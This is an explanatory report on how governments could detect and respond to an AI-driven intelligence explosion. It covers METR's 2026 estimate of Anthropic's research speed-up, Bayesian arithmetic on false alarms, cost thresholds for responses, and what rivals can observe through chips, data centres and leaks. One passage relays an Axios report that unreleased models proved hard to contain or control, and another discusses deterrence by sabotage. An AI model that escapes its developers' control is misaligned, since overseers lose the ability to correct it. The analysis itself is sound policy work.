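The company's account changed over the summer. In its report on AI-built AI, it said that AI was already accelerating its development work. Mowshowitz notes that in the system card for Opus 5.5, published in late September, the company put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

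By then, METR staff were examining the company from the inside. Bot Mutiny reports that they worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

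*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to care about the result. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

On 5 November, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had therefore made about two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

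| Estimate | Start of the faster period | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, record-setting models from all developers | April 2024 | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 (90% interval) |
| Anthropic, its own models | November 2025 or February 2026 | 1.86 or 4.28 | Depends on the breakpoint |
| METR, Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| METR, models from all developers | October 2025 | 1.4 | No interval reported |

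The 1.9 estimate is much more robust than Anthropic's April figures because METR had a full year of data after the break (t in the formula above), so moving the break by two months made much less difference. But the estimate doesn't independently confirm the April signal, because its data included Mythos Preview.

The Mythos Preview jump probably does not account for the whole result. At the old pace of about 15.5 points a year, a 1.9-fold speed-up means roughly 14 extra points over the year, and Mythos Preview had been only about five points above the line. Unreleased models supplied important evidence for the rest, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Without them, Mowshowitz writes, one could still argue that progress had jumped once at Mythos Preview and then continued at its old rate.

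The figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. METR gave two possible reasons why it was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, so some of its apparent acceleration was just the scores catching up with that ability. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would inflate their scores and could hide part of the real change. A government worried about one company would care most about the 1.9, but the 1.4 is a better guide to whether the whole field had sped up.

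All these figures are for well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely they reflect real-world ability. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks were also close to the maximum. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress would still have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. If the overall speed-up was really 1.4, the same share would mean that AI had raised the pace by only about a third of its old level.

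Investigators can't determine this share from benchmark scores alone. They have to estimate what the company would have achieved without AI, which requires records of who did the work, what computing power they used and which problems delayed them.

METR had enough of this information to confidently rule out one explanation, faster growth in training compute. This makes it less likely that bigger training runs explain the year's progress as a whole, although Mythos Preview may still have been an unusually large model. METR also thought causes other than AI had mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

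That last judgment helps reconcile METR's conclusion with Anthropic's. Human researchers could have produced the advances behind Mythos Preview, as the company said in April, and AI could still have become the main cause of faster progress by October.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They covered estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Cotra says Anthropic also deleted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up.

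The missing evidence might not have settled the argument anyway. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. METR criticised the deletions even though it acknowledged that doing so could lose it access to companies in future, which is a modest reason to trust it.

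### What could an observer justifiably have believed?

In April, a careful observer could have believed that Anthropic had made an unusually good model, probably without AI doing most of the work. Nobody could yet tell whether the jump was the start of a faster trend. The evidence did not justify telling a government that an intelligence explosion had started, and quoting the 4.28 without the 1.86 would have been misleading.

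Anthropic's explanation did not justify calling the signal false either, because it covered only the cause of one jump, and Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. Someone who heard "human research, not AI assistance" and concluded that nothing had changed would have confused the cause of the jump with whether progress had sped up. Opus 4.7's return to the old trend line would have reinforced that mistake, because it seemed to show that the alarm was false.

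By November the same observer could have believed that progress at Anthropic was probably about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Both beliefs required some trust in METR. The smallest estimate, 1.1, would mean that little had changed, and outsiders could not examine the best evidence against it.

This was still not an intelligence explosion, but it could have been an early stage of one. An average over one year can't show whether the acceleration sustains itself. Cotra warns that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further in that time. But diminishing returns could hold the pace at about double, or bring it back down. The November evidence therefore fits both a real warning and a false one in which AI speeds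 up research but the loop never sustains itself.

METR later found an acceleration, but that does not mean an alarm in April would have been justified, because the April graph would have looked the same if every later model had fallen back to the old trend. It was reasonable to leave the question open and look again when more models had come out.

A jump in progress caused by humans can also help start a feedback loop. Once Mythos Preview existed, Anthropic's researchers could use it in their work, regardless of whether humans or AI had made the discoveries behind it. An observer who dismissed the jump because humans had caused it might have stopped watching just as the model began to contribute to the development of its successors.

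## How likely is it that a given warning is false, and when is it right to act on one?

An indicator of an intelligence explosion can be accurate and still give mostly false alarms. If explosions rarely begin, the indicator has many more chances to give a false alarm than a true one. How much to trust an alarm therefore depends on how likely an explosion was before the alarm sounded. Whether to act on it also depends on how much harm the response would do if the alarm were false.

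### The arithmetic of a single alarm

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is true:

P(true) = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the chance that the indicator sounds if an explosion has begun, and f is the chance that it sounds if none has.

In an invented example, a government checks one indicator every quarter. The chance that an intelligence explosion begins in any quarter is 2%, the indicator detects 90% of real onsets, and it gives a false alarm in 10% of the quarters without one. Out of 1,000 quarters, 20 would contain an onset, and the indicator would sound in 18 of them. It would also sound in 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or 15.5%, would be true.

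An alarm raises the probability of an explosion nearly eightfold, from 2% to about 16%. This is far below the 90%, which is easily mistaken for the chance that an alarm is true. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 0.2%.

If each quarterly check has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in eight checks, over two years without an intelligence explosion, is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. A government that starts to monitor AI research this way should expect a false alarm fairly soon.

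The problem is worse for rarer events. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* examines testing donated blood for signs of a biological attack. A test that wrongly flagged only one clean donation in 10,000 would give 1,390 false alarms a year. Even with about one attack a year, which is more than the paper considers realistic, only 3.7 donations would be true positives, so about one alarm in 380 would be real.

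Nobody knows the values of d and f for any indicator of an intelligence explosion. Analysts can estimate f roughly from past data by counting how often an indicator would have gone off in years when no explosion followed. The acceleration of 2024 would probably have set off several indicators. Analysts can't measure d this way, because no explosion has ever happened.

### What a second indicator adds

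The calculation is simpler with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of an explosion by d/f, which is 9 in the example. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49, so one alarm makes them 9 to 49. If a second, independent indicator with the same error rates also gives an alarm, the odds become 81 to 49, a probability of 62%. If the second indicator gives no alarm, the probability falls back to 2%.

Independence here means that a false alarm from one indicator does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. The share of code written by AI and the staff's estimates of their own speed, for example, are not independent. Suppose that when one indicator gives a false alarm, the other does too 80% of the time. The probability of an explosion when both sound is then only 17%, hardly more than after a single alarm.

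A government could respond only when two independent indicators sound together. It would have a false alarm in 1% of quiet quarters instead of 10%, and the chance of at least one false alarm over two quiet years would drop from 57% to 8%. But it would catch only 81% of real onsets instead of 90%, so it would miss nearly twice as many.

Some evidence from public health suggests that combining sources helps. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* tested ways of predicting COVID-19 outbreaks in American counties from online activity. Two warning systems that each relied on a single Google search term gave 374 and 479 false alarms, while one that combined several sources gave 110. However, the researchers could learn which combinations worked by checking their warnings against hundreds of real outbreaks.

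### The dispute over the base rate

Two analysts can agree completely about an indicator and still disagree about what its alarm means. With the same error rates as before, the results for different base rates are:

| Chance of onset per quarter | Chance of onset within two years | One alarm is true | Two independent alarms are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 4% | 29% |
| 2% | 15% | 15.5% | 62% |
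| 5% | 34% | 32% | 81% |
| 20% | 83% | 69% | 95% |

After a quarter with no warning, an analyst in the bottom row would still assign a probability of 2.7%, which is higher than an analyst in the 2% row would have assigned before checking the indicator. Better measurement would help both analysts, but they disagree mostly about the base rate.

Sceptics can estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion from history. About 280 quarters have passed since AI became a research field in 1956, all without an explosion. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance for the next quarter at 1 in 282, or 0.35%. A single alarm would then have a 3% chance of being true.

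They also have reasons to doubt that the process would run away even if AI did most of the research. The philosopher David Thorstad points to diminishing returns and bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion seriously, acknowledge that economists have tested their growth models only on growth of a few percent a year. They also note that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028.

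The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. Slow adoption is a stronger argument against rapid change in the whole economy than against a burst of progress inside a few AI companies, which adopt their own tools at once.

Those who think an explosion may be near reply that most of the 280 quarters are irrelevant, because AI could not do research in them. Chan and colleagues cite some tentative extrapolations that AI will be able to complete research projects that take a person months by mid-2028, and they think policymakers should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which also supports a base rate well above the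 historical one.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power, and five mentioned data. Many expected AI to find it harder to come up with good research ideas than to carry them out. One doctoral student argued that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will change a field, which would make it hard to train a model to find them.

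Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Each group had explanations for the other's view. A company researcher said that people inside the labs had repeatedly seen objections to AI progress turn out to be wrong. Academics pointed out that companies have investors to impress and that the field has a long record of broken promises. Academics have incentives too. One said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

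The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many are on each side. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some were recruited through the interviewers' own contacts. All the interviews took place before the acceleration of 2026, and nobody gave a probability per quarter.

A base rate of 0.35% now seems too low, because AI does a growing share of the research and the pace has measurably changed. But 20% per quarter implies an 83% chance of an explosion within two years, which is hard to justify when the returns to research effort, r, could be above or below the level at which the loop speeds up. A few percent per quarter is easier to defend, although this is a judgment.

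Anyone who raises the base rate because of recent evidence should not count that evidence again as a warning. An analyst who moved from 0.35% to 5% because of METR's report cannot then treat the same report as an alarm and move to 32%.

Officials in different countries may also start from different base rates. Participants who knew the Chinese AI community told Field and colleagues that scepticism about an explosion was widespread there, though the evidence for this is thin. If officials in Beijing started at 2% and officials in Washington at 20%, those in Beijing would think the same alarm was probably false, while those in Washington would think it was probably true.

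### When the probability is high enough to act

Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, C the cost of responding to a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss. Responding costs (1 − p) × C on average, and ignoring the alarm costs p × M. Responding is therefore better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + M)

Weather forecasters use the same rule in a slightly different form. In *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, the best strategy is to act whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. C is the price of protection, which people pay whether or not bad weather comes, and L is the loss bad weather causes them if they are unprotected. The two forms agree because people who fail to protect themselves lose L but save C, so a miss costs them a net L − C.

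*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the rule to checking answers from AI systems. If an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, a review is worth paying for when it costs 20% of the loss from a faulty answer, but not when it costs 40%. Because the same probability can justify a response for one person but not for another, an organisation that monitors AI progress would be more useful if it published its probability along with any alarm.

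Governments could respond to a warning of an intelligence explosion in many ways, with very different costs. The figures here are invented to show how the rule works:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the company for more data | 1/99 of a miss | 1% |
| Pause use of the newest model for a month | 1/9 of a miss | 10% |
| Start a national crash programme | Same as a miss | 50% |
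| Attack a rival's data centres | 9 times a miss | 90% |

With a 2% base rate, a single alarm has a 15.5% chance of being true, which is enough to justify asking for data and a short pause. Two independent alarms raise the chance to 62%, which would also justify the crash programme. Nothing in the example justifies the attack. An alarm that is probably false can therefore still be a good reason to look more closely, even before anyone has settled whether it is true.

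Whether a government can undo its response also matters. The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can usually also wait for another reading. If it pauses a model and a second indicator then shows no sign of an explosion, it can end the pause and lose only a few weeks, but if it has already launched an attack, that reading comes too late. An irreversible response therefore requires a higher probability that the warning is true than the formula gives, unless waiting is very dangerous. Waiting might be that dangerous during a real explosion, because the first months could decide who gains a lasting lead.

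M should also include only the harm that the response would prevent. If sabotage would delay a rival by six months but leave the underlying danger in place, M is the value of six months' delay. This raises the threshold for drastic measures that don't solve the problem.

Some people think a miss could lead to human extinction, which would make M extremely large. The rule would then support precautions that do little harm, even if the warning is very unlikely to be true. It would not support an attack on a nuclear power in the same way, because attacking on a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

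### Evidence from volcanoes

Volcanologists face a similar choice between accepting frequent small losses and risking a rare disaster. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) applied a machine-learning model to past seismic data from five volcanoes and calculated what would have happened if the authorities had acted on its alarms.

At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the model gave 40 false alarms but would still have reduced losses by about 90%. Closing hiking trails does little harm compared with dozens of deaths. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where 22 people died in 2019, the researchers assumed that each false alarm cost half a million dollars and that one missed eruption in five caused $20 million of damage. Acting on the forecasts would have cut total costs by more than 30%. Both results are based on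 the assumption that people would have obeyed every warning.

This is good evidence for tolerating many false alarms when the response is cheap and temporary, but we can infer little from it about expensive responses. The researchers found that the costs of false alarms can exceed the savings for years, so a high false-alarm rate is worthwhile only over a long period with several eruptions. An intelligence explosion would probably happen once at most, and a government whose precautions cost too much could abandon them before they were needed.

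Ardid and colleagues could identify the best alarm threshold only after the fact. They recommend that authorities start with one that works reasonably well across a wide range of possible costs, then adjust it as they gain experience. Governments watching AI could start the same way, but they will have no record of past intelligence explosions to help them adjust the threshold.

### Do false alarms make people ignore later ones?

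If a false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next warning, it does more harm than the needless response alone. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from US tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. This was about as large as the effect of longer warning times, so forecasters could not expect to save lives by accepting more false alarms in exchange for earlier warnings.

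Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people soon after severe weather about what they had done. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but they did not seem to know that false alarms were more common there. Nearly 65% of all respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. The researchers urged significant caution about their result, and many earlier studies of other hazards had found no such effect.

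*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) then found the opposite in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of a county's tornado warnings that were false did not predict whether people took protective action. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. People who thought false alarms were frequent were, if anything, more likely to act.

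The casualty data seem more persuasive than the surveys, because respondents may misremember or exaggerate what they did. But places with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure. False alarms seem likely to have a modest effect, and its size probably depends on how much people trust whoever issues the warning.

The officials and company staff who would receive a warning about AI are professionals, so studies of people who work with alarms may be more relevant. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that engineers in safety-critical workplaces usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. Most alarms are then false, and operators can come to trust them less and respond more slowly. Results from driving simulators are more mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*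 cites one experiment in which false alarms helped, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

The cost rule can account for lost trust. Suppose that a false alarm makes officials five percentage points less likely to act on a later true one, and that the chance of a later explosion is 15%. This adds 0.75% of M to the harm from the false alarm. In the invented table, it would raise the threshold for asking a company for data from 1% to about 1.7%. Even a loss of fifty percentage points would raise the threshold only to about 8%, still below the 15.5% probability that follows a single alarm. Fear of losing trust is therefore a weak reason to hold back a mild response, though it is a good reason to describe an uncertain alarm as uncertain.

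### Would any signal create agreement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that no sign would ever settle in time whether AI was close to matching people across most intellectual tasks. His argument applies just as well to an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than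 smoke under a door, but it lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky expected the signs of advanced AI to be ambiguous, like the smoke. Someone could always dismiss an impressive result by saying the task was easier than people had thought. Experts' doubts would not be much of a guide either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argued that people who do not know how to build something tend to say it is decades away, whether or not it is. He chose cases in which the experts were wrong, but he acknowledged that such forecasts are sometimes right.

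Grace (2021), who studies forecasts of AI progress, agreed with about half of this but thought that Yudkowsky had misunderstood fire alarms, which people often ignore. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She thinks people usually come to accept a danger gradually, as evidence builds up and a few of them risk embarrassment by speaking first. An alarm can help even if it doesn't convince everyone, because it gives a cautious person something objective to point to.

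*Beyond fire alarms*, a summary of her essay, adds that people took many precautions against climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons, even though there was no single moment when worrying about them became acceptable.

Later events support Grace's account of how concern spreads. In 2026, leading figures from AI companies and universities signed Chan and colleagues' call for urgent preparation, though no single event had proved that an explosion was coming. Yudkowsky seems right that the signs would remain open to dispute, since even METR's evidence did not settle the question.

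Under Bayes' rule, two analysts who start out 2% and 20% sure would both be more than 99% sure after four independent alarms of the strength used here. But they might never agree if the analyst who started at 2% thought all four alarms had a common cause. Real indicators overlap so much that this objection would often be reasonable.

People can agree on how to respond to a warning without agreeing on how likely it is to be false. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people leave a building when a fire alarm sounds partly because they have practised it since childhood. They don't first have to agree that there is a fire.

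## What can a rival government see of another country's AI research?

A foreign government would have to judge a warning of an intelligence explosion with much less evidence than the company developing the AI has. It can test released models, photograph data centres from space, read what companies publish and run spies. None of this directly shows how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evidence it does get also passes through several people with their own interests before reaching a leader.

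### From the laboratory to a foreign leader

Distortion starts with the company's own measurements. In April, Anthropic could calculate from the same graph that its progress had sped up by a factor of either 1.86 or 4.28. If a spy stole a slide showing only the higher figure, the slide would be genuine but misleading.

Public statements are also hard to interpret, because companies write them with investors and regulators in mind. Companies leave information out too, as Anthropic did when it removed most of METR's best evidence.

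Official language can mislead too. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but agencies now use it for existing models. The NSA, the American code-breaking agency, lists a Super Intelligence Security Center on its website. A foreign analyst who tracked American priorities by counting mentions of superintelligence would have seen a jump that autumn caused only by the change in vocabulary.

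Leaks and spying can reveal what public statements leave out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, whistleblowers and accidental leaks among the ways to gain confidence that nobody is doing secret AI work. Lawfare notes that traditional spycraft takes far less effort than a complicated hack, even for a sophisticated adversary. But spies can't learn what the company itself doesn't know, and leakers are often trying to win a dispute at work, which may bias what they disclose.

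Analysts then shorten what they receive. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was 1.9 times as fast as before, with other reasonable methods giving 1.1 to 2.9. A newspaper might print this as "twice as fast". An embassy could then report that AI has doubled the pace of American AI research, and an analyst could write in a one-page brief for the head of government that American AI is improving itself. The leader would see neither the estimate nor its uncertainty, even though nobody had lied.

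Leaders and their advisers also have their own worries. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The first of the six AI risks he listed was the threat to China's political system. A ministry with those priorities may send its leaders a report about American AI as a weapon sooner than a careful estimate of research speed.

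### Chips, buildings and power

Outsiders can count chips fairly well. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Finding out what those companies do with the chips is much harder. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

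A company that rushes to buy chips may be about to run millions of automated researchers, but it may also expect more customers or fear that export controls will soon cut off its supply.

Large data centres are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts recognise them in satellite images by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. The analysts estimate a site's power from the size and number of its cooling units, and believe that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. They can still make large mistakes. They once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

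Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the figure could be from 30% to 79%. Intelligence agencies presumably see more, but satellites detect data centres less reliably below about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than putting one under the sea, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention. Some of the computing power behind a real intelligence explosion could therefore go undetected.

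Even a good photograph doesn't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site matches the performance of about 199,000 H100 chips, but it marks the site's user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Companies often keep their rental agreements secret, so a new building might house automated research or serve chatbot users.

Power use could in principle help show whether a site is training AI models. Training a large model makes power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a method that looks for this rhythm at a site's power meter. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a site that did no training would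 still trigger about three false alarms a day. With a full day of data and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the method still detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found.

These are good results, but a foreign government would need a meter at the site, and the method also flags other work with a similar pattern of power use. The method is also designed to detect training, whereas AI systems that read, write code and plan experiments would mostly be running existing models. The power use of many such systems might look much like that of a busy chatbot service.

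A more basic problem with all the physical signs is that a software intelligence explosion could run on chips a company already has. A government that watched only construction sites and chip sales could therefore miss it.

### Hiring, publications and secrecy

Hiring is an ambiguous sign of an intelligence explosion because an explosion could increase or reduce it. A company whose AI did most of the research might stop recruiting, or it might hire more people to supervise the AI. A company short of money would also stop recruiting, and one that had just raised money would hire. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, and only two of them include monitoring where researchers work.

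A halt in publications has revealed a secret weapons program before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that a bomb must be under development. The halt stood out because physicists had published freely until then. A similar halt in AI research would be weaker evidence, because the leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret from competitors, and a researcher who stops publishing may have joined one of them.

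Companies might tighten security to protect a decisive breakthrough, but they might also do it to guard against ordinary thieves and competitors. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) covers a dispute in which American agencies accused six Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. A company that believed the accusation would restrict access to its models whether or not its research was speeding up.

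Sudden contact between a company and its government might only precede an ordinary product launch, though it could look more alarming to a rival. In June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), so officials and engineers would meet before many launches. An observer who knew when these meetings were due would learn more from one held at another time.

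### The Q* rumours of 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Reuters then reported that several researchers had warned the board in a letter about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Some staff connected the discovery with a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter.

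Much of the alarm proved unfounded. After a review, a law firm concluded in March 2024 that the board had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. But the project was real, and Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry. That September, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model.

A foreign analyst who believed the most dramatic version of the story in 2023 would have raised a false alarm, while one who dismissed it entirely would have missed early news of an important advance. The useful part was the modest technical detail about mathematics, which the talk of a threat to humanity made easy to overlook.

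### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that more than two dozen sources had described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said that in internal tests the models had become "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control".

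With that many sources, the story is unlikely to have come from one disgruntled employee. But the sources were anonymous, and some had a stake in a debate inside the companies about whether to stop training new models. The companies' replies didn't settle much either. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

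Outsiders could check one part of the story. Mills pointed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, that an Anthropic mathematician had presented using an unreleased model. A proof shows that a model is very good at mathematics, but not that the company can't control it or that it has made AI research faster.

One headline on the story called the models "too powerful to ever release", but the article reported that they had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field and that some insiders thought the control problem was fixable.

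The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If they did, foreign governments could not test those models directly and would depend more on leaks like this one.

### A discovery with its methods withheld

Eight days later, American officials announced that AI companies had found problems with some current cryptography. The NSA and two other agencies said jointly that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" on the same day, and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption, according to Matishak and Martin's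 *Feds* (2026).

The wording changed as the news reached China. *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, said that the companies' findings could pose a 重大 ("significant" or "major") threat to some widely used encryption. The headline of another Chinese report, 中原网's *美国发警告：AI重大威胁* (2026), translates as "US issues warning: AI major threat". The headline left out encryption, though the report itself still explained that the threat was to encryption.

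Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that researchers at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said these weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

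There was good reason to withhold the methods, since publishing them could help attackers, but without them outsiders couldn't judge how hard the discoveries had been. Without the dates, they also couldn't tell whether the results had come in a sudden burst or over many months. A responsible company may have to release less evidence when its discovery is more dangerous.

The statement described three of the signs that a foreign analyst would watch for: the companies had withheld research, tightened security around their most capable models and worked closely with the government. In the invented example from the previous section, an alarm multiplied the odds of an explosion by nine. If an analyst multiplied the odds by nine for each sign, as though the three were independent, a 2% probability would rise to 94%. But all three had the same cause, so the analyst should multiply by nine at most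 once, which would give about 16%. Even that is too high, because the companies had given an explanation that didn't involve an explosion.

### Arnold's observability problem

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks such difficulties undermine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Such threats make sense only if states can see what their rivals are doing. In AI Frontiers, Arnold gives four reasons why they often can't. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to Arnold and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

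Arnold first objects that chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms or more efficient learning can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 and had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja would instead watch for a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help. They add that deterrence can work without an exact threshold, as it does for cyberattacks on power grids. Fully automated research is a sensible thing to watch for, but it is one of the hardest things to see from outside. Automation also arrives gradually, so a spy might find AI doing most of the research and humans still directing the rest.

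He also fears that progress will come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. Most projections, though, put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which suggests there would be time to act. Chan and colleagues' very uncertain estimate of about 17 months for a tenfold acceleration is consistent with this. But a rival might not notice the start. American agencies took nearly four years to correct their missile forecasts, so a year or two may leave less time to act than it seems.

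Another difficulty is the number of places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies working on advanced AI, some with several sites, and more in Europe. He thinks China has the easier task, because Western companies have had poor security, while Chinese firms are harder to infiltrate. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. That helps a government find the buildings, but not see what research is happening inside. Their argument also relied on lax security, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since tightened around their best models. This protects against theft, but also makes it harder for a frightened rival to discover that nothing unusual is happening.

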